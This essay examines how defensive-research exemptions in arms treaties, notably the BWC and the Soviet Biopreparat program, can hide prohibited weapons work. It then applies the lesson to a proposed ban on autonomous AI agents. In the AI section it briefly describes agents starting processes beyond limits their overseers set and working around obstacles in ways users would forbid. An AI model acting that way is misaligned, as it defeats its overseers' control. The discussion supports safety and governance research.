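# Defensive-research exemptions as cover for prohibited weapons programs, and what they imply for a ban on autonomous AI

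## Research exemptions and how they can hide forbidden work

A research exemption is a clause or gap in a ban that leaves some research on the banned thing lawful. Treaties against weapons commonly contain one. States that have renounced germ weapons may still grow dangerous germs to develop vaccines, and states that have renounced nuclear weapons may still build reactors. A government that wants the weapon anyway can present weapons work as permitted research, as the Soviet Union did through an organization called Biopreparat. It can also do something very close to the banned act under a civil label, as India did in 1974 when it tested a "peaceful" nuclear explosive. A ban on AI systems that act on their own would face the same problem, because the people trying to make such systems safe may need to build some.

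Most of the history of research exemptions comes from two treaties. One is the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975. *Biological Weapons Convention*, an introduction by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), describes it as the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction and puts its membership at 189 states. Those states have not yet agreed on how to check compliance. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists verification among seven areas in which a working group is due to make recommendations to a review conference in 2027.

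Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, members that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1967 may not acquire one and must accept international safeguards on their nuclear material. The treaty's text, in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, also affirms an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, including research.

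### Why bans leave research lawful

A state that gives up poison gas still wants masks, detectors and antidotes in case somebody breaks the ban or never joins it, and somebody has to test them against poison. Studying a weapon or threat in order to protect against it is called *defensive research*. Under *Article X* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), nothing in the convention impedes a member's right to research means of protection. Members may also use limited amounts of chemicals that have few or no uses except as weapons. The negotiators knew that knowledge and equipment from a protective program could help chemical weapons spread, and OPCW's *Ensuring Preparedness* gives that concern as the reason members must report on their programs every year.

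The other main reason for these exemptions is civil benefit. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe study twenty-four technologies that modern states have used to arm themselves, and they observe that every modern arms control agreement limits something with at least some civilian use. Biology and chemistry have enormous civilian use because both industries reach into many sectors of the economy, while only a few specialized military units have the weapons.

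Governments want the security that a ban brings, but they will not give up their vaccines, power stations or defenses against a state that cheats to get it. Vaynman and Volpe treat this as the basic dilemma of cooperation over such technologies. A ban with no exemption would require each state to give up all of these and trust that its rivals had done the same, and few would sign. In practice a ban has to include an exemption, so most of the argument is about how wide it should be and what conditions it should carry.

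### The purpose test, and how a court applied one

Drafters often write the exemption as a *purpose test*, a rule that makes the same activity lawful or unlawful depending on its purpose. Under such a rule, a laboratory may grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. Specialists call the BWC's version the general purpose criterion, the term used in PreventionWeb's *Biological Agents*. Tucker points out in *Biological Threat Assessment* that a definition by purpose keeps new technology from making the treaty outdated, since an agent that nobody has invented yet falls under the ban as soon as somebody makes it for a hostile end. The drawback is that an outsider has to judge what a laboratory is for.

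The whaling convention lets a state issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", and Japan had issued them for a large Antarctic program called JARPA II. In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice held by twelve votes to four that the permits fell outside the exemption. The judges accepted that JARPA II involved science, but asked whether its design and conduct were reasonable in relation to its stated research aims. They held that the answer could not depend simply on Japan's own view.

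The judges relied on ordinary evidence about how the program was run. Japan had not studied whether non-lethal methods would be enough. It killed far fewer fin and humpback whales than the science required under its own plan. The program had no end date, had produced few publications, and involved little cooperation with other research in the region. A court can therefore apply a purpose test by checking whether the means fit the declared end, without knowing what officials privately intended. But this is easy to check for whaling, because dead whales can be counted and Japan had submitted its research plan to an international scientific committee. A court would have much less evidence about a military laboratory.

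### Dual use, cover and breakout

Purpose is hard to judge because so much equipment is *dual use*, meaning it has both a permitted and a forbidden use. Vaynman and Volpe give the example of a net that clears debris from orbit, which closely resembles a weapon for taking down satellites. A technology's *distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell its forbidden use from its permitted one. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, while many military drones look just like civilian ones. Vaynman and Volpe divide distinguishability into four parts: whether the military and civilian versions differ physically, whether states develop them by different routes, whether states deploy them differently, and how long it takes to convert one into the other.

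When lawful and forbidden activities are hard to tell apart, a state can find *cover*, a lawful activity, real or pretended, that explains away the visible signs of a forbidden one. In the whaling case, Australia accused Japan of passing off a large commercial hunt as a research program, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on environmental diplomacy.

Two further terms describe a state that has not yet broken any rule. *Latent capability* is the ability to produce a banned thing quickly, without having produced it yet. A country that enriches uranium for its power stations and knows how to build a warhead has this capability. *Breakout time* is the time between a decision to break a ban and possession of the banned capability. If that country would need eight months from the order to the finished bomb, its breakout time is eight months. Breakout time matters relative to how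 long other states need to notice and respond. If it is short, the country may have the weapon before anybody has looked.

### Three ways an exemption can fail

A weapons program leaves traces, such as buildings, guards, purchases and specialists who stop publishing. Any of these would be incriminating under a total ban on the underlying work, but an exemption lets the state give each one an innocent explanation. *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research* reprints several lists that US agencies drew up for telling a germ-weapons plant from a legitimate one, and shows how single items mislead. One list includes high security and the possession of germs not native to the area, yet the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention certainly has such germs, and very likely the security too. Combining many signs works better, and forty of them together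 seemed to separate a weapons site from a commercial one reasonably well. But a defensive military laboratory is harder to tell from a weapons site than a commercial drug factory is, because it also has the guards, dangerous strains and test chambers, and it is the more likely disguise.

**Lawful preparation.** A state can do only what the exemption allows, declare it if asked, and still end up with most of what a violation would require. Inspectors can visit every site and truthfully report that all is in order. The state may not even have planned this, since a country with a large vaccine industry has part of a germ-weapons capability whether or not it wants one. The danger therefore depends on how short the breakout time has become, and neither the state's motive nor a clean inspection record is a good guide to it. Accusations of this kind are also easy to make. A Chinese general and his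 co-authors wrote that the United States had kept a "latent capability" in biological warfare after 1969 through defensive research at an Army laboratory. *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions* quotes the charge as an example of superficial and confused Chinese writing on the subject. But the charge could be partly true of any country with a serious biodefense program, and nothing in the treaty makes such a capability an offense.

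Honest defensive research can look like a violation. Tucker, writing in 2004 about the rapid growth of American biodefense after the anthrax letters of 2001, called this the "biological security dilemma". Offensive and defensive research differ mainly in intent, which is hard to read, so cautious governments respond to what a rival could do, whatever it says it means to do. They begin similar studies to avoid falling behind, and those studies can gain momentum that carries them into prohibited work. Secrecy makes the problem worse. Tucker noted that the security rules the United States adopted to keep germs away from terrorists also made its laboratories harder for outsiders to see into.

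People often mistake defensive research for offensive research. In 2001 a German campaign group, the Sunshine Project, charged that the German army's medical laboratories had moved into offensive research, partly on the grounds that they had put an antibiotic-resistance gene into the bacterium that causes tularemia. *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions* explains that the strain came from a Swedish defense laboratory with resistance genes already in it. The genes were ordinary markers for cloning, and they protected the bacterium against drugs that are not the preferred treatment for the disease. The group later conceded that an aggressive purpose could surely be ruled out.

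There is less evidence that a rival would then arm because of the misreading. Tucker warned of an arms race but did not document one. In the closest historical case, Soviet officials believed that the United States had never ended its germ-weapons program, and this belief gave their own program some impetus, according to *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a Federation of American Scientists review of the standard history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. But an American disinformation campaign of the late 1960s, which falsely implied that a secret program existed, may have strengthened that belief. The case is therefore good evidence that suspicion can feed a weapons program, but it does little to show that honest vaccine research is enough to create the suspicion.

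### How this differs from plain secrecy

A state can also hide a weapons program without any exemption, in an unmarked building or under a mountain. Removing the exemption from the treaty would leave that program as illegal and as hard to find as before. It would, however, remove the excuse for a weapons program inside a declared vaccine institute, because the institute's own equipment would be a violation. A state with a short breakout time would have to dismantle what it had lawfully built, and a rival would have no permitted defensive work to misread. Everyone would also lose the vaccines that this work produces.

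Cover also helps a government after discovery. Once a foreign intelligence service finds a secret weapons plant, the accused government can say little in its defense, but if the plant has a cover, the argument about its purpose can go on for years. Real programs mix secrecy and cover. The Soviet program relied on classification as well as deception, and a government that classifies honest defensive research, as the United States has at times, adds to the suspicion that the research attracts.

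### Agentic AI, tool AI and the need for an exemption

This history bears on a proposal to ban, or tightly restrict, AI that acts on its own while leaving more limited AI lawful. *Agentic AI* pursues goals over many steps and takes actions with little human direction. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes such a system as having persistent objectives, planning over multiple steps, using tools to act on other systems and adjusting to the results, and contrasts it with a language model that gives a single reply. *Tool AI* only gives answers or does a narrow task, without pursuing goals of its own over time. For example, a program that estimates the chance of a tumor from a scan is a tool, while a program that is told to shorten a hospital's waiting list and then spends weeks rebooking patients and writing to surgeons is an agent.

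The case for treating them differently is about control. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues that safety risks grow with autonomy because the people in charge set limits in advance, while the agent can keep starting processes outside those limits. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) holds that dangerous agency requires a combination of intelligence, goals and the means to act on the world, and proposes a "Scientist AI" with intelligence but no goals and few means of acting. It also acknowledges that such a system might unexpectedly develop agentic behavior.

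That caveat points to a difficulty in drafting a ban. A sample either is or isn't anthrax, whatever the laboratory intends, but there is no agreed point at which a tool becomes an agent. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI systems, deliberately avoids a yes-or-no definition and treats systems as more or less agentic, depending on factors such as whether they use tools, plan and divide a task into parts. A research exemption would therefore have two unclear boundaries, one between research and use and the other between agent and tool.

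Not all existing proposals draw the boundary at agency. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty that restricts large training runs and research that leads toward superintelligence, although much of its reasoning rests on the danger of AI that does not remain a passive tool. Like a weapons treaty, it leaves room for exceptions. The *Summary* from MIRI, whose staff wrote the draft, mentions special training runs for narrow safety or medical purposes.

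All the reasons for exemptions in weapons treaties also apply to a ban on autonomous AI. States would want to defend themselves against agents built in violation of the ban, and businesses would want to keep the agents that write their software. Safety researchers would also need an exemption, because some faults appear only when a system acts over a long task. For example, it may work around an obstacle in a way that its users would have forbidden, and a researcher who may study only single answers will not see this. A monitor meant to catch misbehaving agents also has to be tested on one, much as a vaccine has to be tested against the germ. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda that favors a global moratorium, leaves open under what conditions it would be safe to exempt one highly secure and closely monitored project to build AI of general human ability.

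A vaccine laboratory can work with far less of a germ than a military stockpile would hold, so a treaty can permit the small amount and forbid the large one. A similar limit would not work for AI agents, because a laboratory that trains even one capable agent for study can then copy it as often as its computers allow.

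## How the Biological Weapons Convention separates defense from offense

Article I of the BWC allows members to hold germs only of kinds and in amounts that a peaceful purpose would justify, but it gives no figures. *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research*, by Milton Leitenberg, co-author of the standard history of the Soviet program, traces the wording and its origins.

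### Article I, phrase by phrase

Members undertake "never in any circumstances" to "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" two classes of things. The opening phrase rules out even a stockpile kept for retaliation. The verbs cover making and possessing germ weapons. They do not cover use, which the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned, or research.

The first class consists of germs and toxins (poisons that living things produce), "whatever their origin or method of production", so a toxin synthesized by a chemist counts the same as one made by a bacterium. The convention bans these materials when they are "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for a permitted purpose.

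Type and quantity are separate tests. A vaccine laboratory can justify a few vials of anthrax bacteria but not a tonne. Even one vial is hard to justify if the strain has been altered so that no known drug works against it, although a researcher might claim to need it for testing new drugs. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets numerical limits on its most dangerous chemicals, while the BWC leaves both type and quantity to judgment. Limits would be less effective for germs, because a laboratory can grow a large stock from a small one.

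The permitted purposes are "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Prophylactic work prevents disease, mainly through vaccines. Protective work includes masks, detectors and decontamination, and "other peaceful purposes" covers other uses in medicine, farming and industry. An army may run a germ laboratory as long as its work is protective, because "peaceful" does not mean civilian. The word "justification" implies that the holder should be able to give reasons, but Article I names no one to judge them.

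The second class covers weapons, equipment and delivery systems "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes" or in war. The convention makes no exception for small quantities of these, so a single germ bomb is a violation. But the word "designed" means that purpose still matters. A government might build one small bomb to measure how far an enemy's would spread a germ, and then argue that it had designed the bomb for measurement. Leitenberg reports that the United States considers it permissible to develop a single munition for defensive tests. One of the American projects disclosed in 2001 depended on a similar view.

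### The research ban that Britain proposed

Britain wanted the treaty to cover some research as well. The draft it presented on 10 July 1969 would have obliged members "not to conduct, assist or permit research aimed at production" of the forbidden agents and weapons. An earlier British working paper went further and would have given civil health authorities access to any research that might lead to accusations. It would also have opened such research to international investigation if required, and to public scrutiny as far as national security and trade secrets allowed.

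The American and Soviet diplomats who drafted the final text left out the word "research". The British wording, "aimed at production", was still a test of purpose, so a government could have said its research had another aim. The access provisions would probably have mattered more, because they would have let outsiders go and look at work that worried them.

Article I bans the development of biological weapons, so it covers some weapons research. A project becomes illegal when it moves from studying a germ to developing a weapon, but diplomats have never agreed on a precise boundary between research and development.

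### What the United States allowed itself

The United States gave up biological weapons on its own before the treaty existed. National Security Decision Memorandum 35 (NSDM 35), which carried out that decision on 25 November 1969, confined American work to research and development for defensive purposes, such as immunization and safety measures. Under its next sentence, the restriction "does not preclude research into the offensive aspects" of biological agents where that research is necessary to decide what defenses are needed.

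Designing a mask or a vaccine schedule requires knowing how an attacker would spread the germ and how much of it people would breathe in. The study behind the decision accepted that even a purely defensive program would need some offensive research and development. It distinguished defensive from offensive programs mainly by emphasis. A defensive program would concentrate on basic research, warning devices and medical treatment, and an offensive one on mass production, turning germs into weapons and adopting standard designs.

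The United States is in an awkward position to judge other countries' biological programs because of its own defensive work. In January 2002 the US Defense Department said publicly that the government had "ceased all offensive biological research in November 1969", although the directive had expressly kept some of it. Leitenberg asks what evidence would then show that another country's program is offensive. Research into offensive aspects would not, since the United States permits itself to do it. The United States also regards some development and testing as defensive, and it has produced small quantities of germs for defensive work. The difference between defensive and offensive work at each stage is one of degree, and Leitenberg finds no official answer about how much is allowed.

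A doctoral thesis that he quotes gives a rough list of activities that a defensive program cannot easily justify: filling munitions with germs, building delivery vehicles, testing live germs in the open air, making organisms more harmful, and developing production and storage methods. The list is useful for clear cases, but a defensive laboratory also has to store germs, and it may make one more harmful to learn whether a vaccine would still work.

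### Why purpose is hard to observe

Much of the work is the same whether its purpose is defense or offense. In 1969, while the United States still had an offensive program, a Defense Department official was asked how much of the department's chemical and biological research was offensive. He replied that the proportion was difficult to quantify, because much of the work "contributes equally to the defensive or the offensive effort". The program he was describing included weapons, so he had little reason to exaggerate the defensive part.

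Genetic engineering has made defense harder to separate from offense. Researchers can make a germ resistant to antibiotics, change how the immune system recognizes it, make it hardier outside the body, or transfer to it the ability to cause disease. All four changes would interest a weapons designer, but two specialists quoted by Leitenberg, Nixdorff and Bender, say laboratories also make them every day in the search for vaccines and drugs.

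Observers therefore resort to judging intent. In 1984 the international lawyer Richard Falk objected that only intent separated offensive from defensive research, and that this both encouraged abuse and concealed it. A Defense Department official who administered the American biodefense program replied that developing a better definition would be extremely difficult, if not impossible.

Leitenberg had similarly concluded in a 1970 study that one could perhaps tell offensive research from defensive, but that the judgment depended largely on what one already knew or suspected about the country's whole program. He later acknowledged that this reasoning is circular. An analyst who distrusts a country will read its study of airborne germs as weapons work, and may then count the study as a reason for distrust. The German army has faced accusations over a tularemia strain, but the Swedish laboratory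 that supplied the strain never has.

### What an inspector could look for

Even if inspectors can't see intent, they can examine buildings, equipment and staff. In 1993, Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service published a list of signs of a biological weapons program, including special troops trained to use germ weapons, vaccine stocks beyond peacetime needs, outbreaks of diseases foreign to a region, and fermenters (tanks for growing microbes) larger than 50 liters. Leitenberg observes that this list would always have pointed to the Soviet Union's own program. He also calls it "superindicative" because it describes the maximum of everything in a large and ambitious program. A smaller program might show few of these signs.

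The US Armed Forces Medical Intelligence Center drew up a more analytical list in the same year. It compared about forty features of a germ-weapons plant with those of a legitimate one, under five headings: funding and personnel; facilities, security and equipment; technical considerations; safety; and the flow of materials through the plant. The following contrasts come from that list.

| Feature | Weapons plant | Legitimate plant |
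|---|---|---|
| Funding | Military | Private or non-military |
| Security | Guard towers, motion detectors, elite guards | Average; badges at most |
| Strains | Disease-causing or toxic | Harmless |
| Animal tests | Aimed at killing the animals | Aimed at protecting them |
| Air pressure | Draws air in, so that germs stay inside | Pushes air out, so that dirt stays outside |
| Fermenters | Over 500 liters | Large or small |
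| Raw materials | Consumption does not match output | Consumption matches output |
| Filling equipment | For weapons | For bottles |

The air-pressure contrast shows how such a list is meant to work. A drug company keeps clean air flowing outward to avoid contaminating its product, while a plant that grows anthrax keeps air flowing inward to avoid infecting its workers and neighbors. A visitor can check the direction of the flow without asking anyone about intentions.

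But a defensive laboratory must also avoid infecting its workers. It would match the weapons column on air pressure, strains, security and probably funding. Even the animal tests are ambiguous, because a vaccine trial may expose unvaccinated animals to the germ for comparison and expect them to die. The remaining differences are mostly signs of military-scale production, such as equipment for filling weapons, special munitions buildings and a rail or heavy-truck link. A program that is still doing research has none of these. The list could help to catch a weapons plant, but it would be much less useful against a government that stopped just short of building one.

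Two later US lists were not clearly better. The first named signs of a weapons program without contrasting them with signs of legitimate work. These included a fall in scientific publications and poor records to support a "cover story". It also listed personnel to look for, such as microbiologists, virologists, biochemists and veterinarians. Leitenberg thought this part had particularly little value, since thousands of universities, hospitals and companies employ such people. The second list partly adapted the 1993 contrasts and added numbers, such as two scientists per technician in a weapons plant against one scientist per six technicians elsewhere. Leitenberg objected that single signs are weak evidence, that the lists overlap, and that people can dispute individual items.

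Accusations against Cuba show that practice can fall far short of even an imperfect list. In May 2002 John Bolton, a US under secretary of state, said that Cuba had "at least a limited offensive biological warfare research and development effort", but he offered no evidence. Secretary of State Colin Powell then explained that Cuba had the capacity to do such research, which Leitenberg thought was very likely true of every country in Europe.

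Fidel Castro replied that the doors of Cuba's institutions were open. In October a group arranged by the Center for Defense Information, a Washington research organization, spent three days visiting nine Cuban sites. Leitenberg counted eleven relevant institutes in Cuba's own declarations. The visitors saw five of them, including only two of the four with high-containment laboratories, and did not try to check the sites against the indicators. They had said from the start that they were not conducting inspections, so the visit could neither support the charge nor clear Cuba. In 2004 Bolton repeated the accusation but conceded that the intelligence was "problematic".

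### How a good sign can mostly flag the innocent

Even a good sign of a violation can mislead when violations are rare. Suppose that 100 countries have biodefense programs, that three of them hide weapons work, and that some sign appears in 90 percent of the violators' programs but only 10 percent of the innocent ones. This sign would be much better than high security or a military budget.

On average the sign will flag 2.7 of the three violators. It will also flag 9.7 of the 97 innocent programs, because 10 percent of a large group is still a fair number. The share of flagged programs that are guilty is therefore

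2.7 ÷ (2.7 + 9.7) ≈ 0.22,

or about 22 percent. Nearly four out of five accusations based on this sign alone would be false. The sign is far more useful for clearing programs, because among those it does not flag only about one in 300 is guilty.

A second sign can help a great deal. If it is as accurate as the first and independent of it, about 71 percent of the programs that show both will be guilty. This helps explain why about forty contrasts seemed to work together when single ones did not. But independent signs are hard to find. Guards, dangerous strains, exhaust filters and military funding tend to occur together in any defensive laboratory, so an inspector who finds all four has learned little more than one who finds only the first.

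A sign that rarely appears in innocent programs is more useful, even if it misses many violators. Suppose that equipment for filling weapons turned up in half of the guilty programs and 1 percent of the innocent ones. About 61 percent of the flagged programs would then be guilty, but half of the guilty programs would go unflagged.

These figures are only illustrative, because nobody knows how many violators there are. From 1988 the US government repeatedly named nine countries as having offensive programs, and it later raised the count to thirteen without naming the other four. After the invasion of Iraq had shown how wrong such intelligence could be, Leitenberg complained that the government had never disclosed its evidence.

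### When states can accept inspection

Better evidence usually requires letting in foreign inspectors, and governments weigh what else those inspectors will learn. Vaynman and Volpe build their theory of arms control on this problem. The theory has two factors. Distinguishability determines how closely states must look to catch a violation, and *integration* is how widely a technology is used across a country's armed forces and civil economy. The wider the use, the more an inspector may learn about matters outside the agreement. For example, an inspector who visits a shipyard to count battleships may also see how the yard builds submarines.

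The two properties together give four situations. The examples are theirs.

| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell military from civil** | Long-range ballistic missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: states rely on intelligence or limited access |
| **Hard to tell military from civil** | Nuclear technology: states need close inspection and can accept it | Drones, cyber weapons, space systems: agreement almost always fails |

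Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination a "dead zone" because states cannot detect cheating without close inspections, which would reveal too much about their militaries. Their main example is the failed attempts by the United States and the Soviet Union to limit anti-satellite weapons. Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are just as hard to tell apart, but governments have allowed inspections of enrichment plants because inspectors there learn little about the rest of a country's armed forces.

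Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory by studying the two properties of each of their twenty-four technologies and the attempts to control it. The results fit the theory well, and covering a whole field of weapons is more convincing than choosing a few favorable cases. However, they had to define the cases themselves because no accepted list of weapon technologies existed, and they judged the two properties from historical case studies. Dividing twenty-four cases among four combinations also leaves only a few in each. Their argument holds other causes constant, and they do not claim that technology alone decides the outcome. Rivalry, domestic politics or the hope of a military advantage could prevent an agreement that is feasible according to the theory.

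Biology does not fit neatly in the table. They describe peaceful and military biotechnology as hard to distinguish, partly because some agents with both uses are microscopic. Biotechnology is widely used, almost entirely for civil purposes, so an inspector in a vaccine factory would endanger commercial secrets more than war plans. An inspector in a biodefense laboratory, however, might learn which diseases the country's soldiers have no protection against.

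The theory predicts trouble over verification, and the BWC has had plenty. But because it is a theory about detecting violations, it does not fully explain how states were able to agree on the ban by leaving inspection out. The Chemical Weapons Convention also fits the theory awkwardly, because it has inspectors even though chemistry is in wide civil use too. The theory is a better guide to what will make inspection difficult than to whether governments will sign a ban.

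### Declarations in place of inspectors

The BWC has a yearly exchange of information among its members instead of inspections. The exchange began in 1987 and covers subjects such as high-containment laboratories, biodefense work, vaccine production and disease outbreaks. The reports, which diplomats call confidence-building measures, are voluntary, and no permanent body checks them.

Many members do not report regularly. According to *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026), 60 of the 189 members have reported every year since 2020, 76 have reported in some of those years, and 53 have not reported at all in that period. By mid-2025, 35 had never submitted a report. The researchers, who work at SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, attribute the gaps more to a lack of staff and administrative capacity than to political resistance, so a missing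 report is also weak evidence of a violation.

The reports have some value. In them, Cuba named high-containment institutes that its visitors failed to see, and other governments can ask about a laboratory once it is declared. But a government that wants to hide weapons work will describe it as defensive or leave it out, and nobody has the right to inspect.

Members can also use the treaty's consultation and complaint procedures in Articles V and VI. Leitenberg noted that the United States had never used them to pursue its accusations against other countries, even when it raised those accusations at the convention's meetings. The procedures depend on the accusing government being willing to show its evidence and the accused government cooperating.

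In the 1990s the treaty's members tried to negotiate a protocol, a legally binding addition to provide for verification. Fifteen countries, including Britain, Brazil, Iran and Germany, reported on trial inspections at research and production sites between 1993 and 2000. The US arms control agency made a few visits, more limited in scope, but did not publish the results because American agencies were hostile to the negotiations as a whole. China pressed for the United States to declare all its biodefense sites and activities. The negotiations ended in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, and the members did not seriously take up verification again for 21 years.

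### The talks at the end of 2026

In 2022, the members' review conference set up the working group that is now considering verification. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block its report. The group missed its target of finishing by the end of 2025 and continued into 2026.

The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which the group's chair circulated that October, would have members set up another working group to develop verification measures, "including possible legally-binding measures", but would not itself create any inspections. The new group would consider checks on and off site, mandatory declarations, rapid investigation of accusations and perhaps a permanent organization. The draft states that voluntary declarations can complement verification but should not replace it. The new group would report to the review conference after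 next, due in 2032, unless members called a special conference sooner.

*The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (Guthrie, 2026) reports that during the August 2026 negotiations, the United States questioned the words "legally-binding", while India wanted any verification to apply equally to all members. Negotiators reached a partial compromise by borrowing language from Article I, and by the end of the week they had agreed on almost all the points that the new group would discuss. The chair also said the 2027 review conference might be able to put some decisions into effect at once.

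By then delegations had accepted 93.5 percent of the report, formally or informally, but each of those agreements lapses if the report as a whole fails. Verification is also tied to largely unrelated disputes. Guthrie judged the one over trade restrictions the hardest. Some importing countries want to be able to challenge a refusal to export biological equipment or materials to them, while exporters want to keep the decision for themselves. Iran and Russia had objected to the report's direction in recent sessions. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that the process "risks imploding" without agreement.

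Some governments hope that technology will make it easier to tell peaceful research from prohibited research. In September 2025 President Trump promised an international effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. Smith and colleagues describe such proposals as largely conceptual. AI could search satellite images, scientific papers and declarations for anomalies, but the two kinds of research often look the same, and the convention has no body to decide what an anomaly means. A more capable system would search the records faster and more thoroughly, but it still couldn't tell the two apart unless the records differed.

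The working group's last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. *AI boosting biological weapons threat*, published by Hürriyet Daily News that day, reported that delegates were still discussing a path toward verification and had until the end of the week to agree on a report for the 2027 conference.

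## How the Soviet Union hid Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the BWC on 10 April 1972, at about the time it was starting the largest germ-weapons program any country has run. The program continued until at least 1992. Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, an organization that looked from outside like a civil drug and biotechnology business. The Soviet government told different audiences different stories about the program, and for many years it was mainly its own people whom it told that the work was defensive. This complicates the common use of the program as proof that a treaty's allowance for defense can hide weapons work.

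Most of what outsiders know about the concealment comes from people who worked in Biopreparat. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed an institute in Leningrad, and Ken Alibek, the organization's first deputy director, defected. Others stayed in Russia and later wrote memoirs or gave interviews. According to FAS, Leitenberg and Zilinskas spoke to about a dozen for their history, although Russia has made it a crime to reveal such information. Insiders can be wrong or self-serving. For example, Alibek claims that Soviet forces used tularemia at Stalingrad in 1942, but slides published by CISSM, the University of Maryland center where Leitenberg works, call this spurious.

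Internal documents are scarcer. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) includes translations of several papers collected by Vitaly Katayev, a staff member of the Communist Party's Central Committee. The Central Committee papers that have come out date from 1986 to 1992, long after the decision to expand the program. British and American officials visited seven sites between 1991 and 1994, but the Defense Ministry ran none of them. *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (Zilinskas, 2006) considers the ministry's own program the larger and more important part. As of 2006, nobody from the ministry had described it truthfully.

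### The decision to expand

The Soviet biological weapons program began in 1928. By the late 1960s it was doing so poorly that the military command considered ending it, according to Igor Domaradskij, a scientist who later worked for Biopreparat. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, suggests two causes. Most senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made biological weapons unnecessary, and Soviet biology had lost a generation of genetics research under Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist whose false theories of inheritance the state backed until 1964.

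Yuri Ovchinnikov, a politically skilled chemist, helped revive the program. He knew that Western scientists were learning to move genes between organisms, and he wanted Soviet laboratories to have the money to do the same. In 1970 or early 1971 he reportedly wrote to the Central Committee that national defense required the new methods, though Pasechnik, the source for this memorandum, had only heard about it from friends and never read it. Ovchinnikov is also said to have remarked that the party would give nobody money for ten new drugs but would fully support one new weapon, a quote that Zilinskas allows may be apocryphal. Several former weapons scientists thought that Ovchinnikov had little interest in the weapons themselves and wanted influence and research funds. His ally in the General Staff was Yefim Smirnov, the general who already ran the program.

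Sources differ on when the Soviet leadership approved the program. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) dates the Central Committee's approval to the end of 1971, and Zilinskas places it between 1969 and 1971. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* dates a secret decree by Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, to 1973. *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly, 2002) and the Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* date Biopreparat's founding to the same year. If the earlier dates are right, Soviet leaders already meant to violate the treaty when they signed it.

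In 1974 a second edict called for the use of biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry. It was genuine civil policy, but it also gave the new institutes a respectable reason to exist. In June 1975, after ratifying the BWC, the Soviet Union told the UN's disarmament conference that it had never had an offensive program and so had no stocks to destroy.

### A civilian organization with military orders

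On paper, Biopreparat belonged to the civil government, though sources disagree about which ministry. It took its orders for weapons work from the Defense Ministry's 15th Directorate, which used a post office box number as its public name. The Defense Ministry was also Biopreparat's only customer for this work and supplied many of its key people. Institutes in the ministries of health and agriculture took orders from the same directorate.

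Biopreparat's four main research institutes were at Obolensk and Lyubuchany near Moscow, at Koltsovo in Siberia, and in Leningrad. Its main production base was at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. Estimates of its size depend on what they count:

| | Staff | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat alone | 30,000 to 40,000 (NTI) | About 38 (NTI) to about 45 (CISSM) |
| Biopreparat and four military institutes | About 60,000 (Congressional Research Service) | |
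| The whole program, all ministries | About 65,000 (NTI) | 40 to 50 (Leitenberg) |

About 9,000 of Biopreparat's employees were key scientists and engineers. Some of its sites did no weapons work, and its real research on drugs and biotechnology made its cover story easier to believe.

According to Alibek, whose account NTI reports, Biopreparat's civil identity let it take up genetic engineering and deal with Western scientists without arousing much suspicion. Kelly, a British inspector who took part in all the later visits, places Biopreparat at the edge of the whole program and believes it gave the military part outward respectability, expertise and technology.

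### Ferment and Problem 5

The program to develop weapons against people was codenamed Ferment. A parallel program, Ekology, covered weapons against animals and crops. The Soviet Union also had a real biological defense program, Problem 5, which mostly did work that the BWC permits.

The name came from a series of five health commissions that Soviet authorities set up in the 1950s and 1960s. The first four dealt with plague, the manufacture of diagnostic tests, and cholera. The fifth dealt with exotic diseases and biological attack. Some sources date it to the 1950s and others to the 1970s. It grew after 1976, when officials began to worry that visitors to the 1980 Moscow Olympics would bring unfamiliar diseases. It operated from the Gamaleya Institute in Moscow and gave much of its work to the anti-plague system, a network of six institutes and about 80 stations that guarded the country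 against plague and other dangerous infections.

Much of this work was useful in its own right. In a project codenamed Lamp, an institute tested all the antibiotics commonly available in the West against bacteria that an enemy might use. The anti-plague system also had mobile teams of about 20 people, who could set up a laboratory within hours and identify the germ behind an outbreak. They were trained for war, but in the 1970s they helped contain cholera in Georgia.

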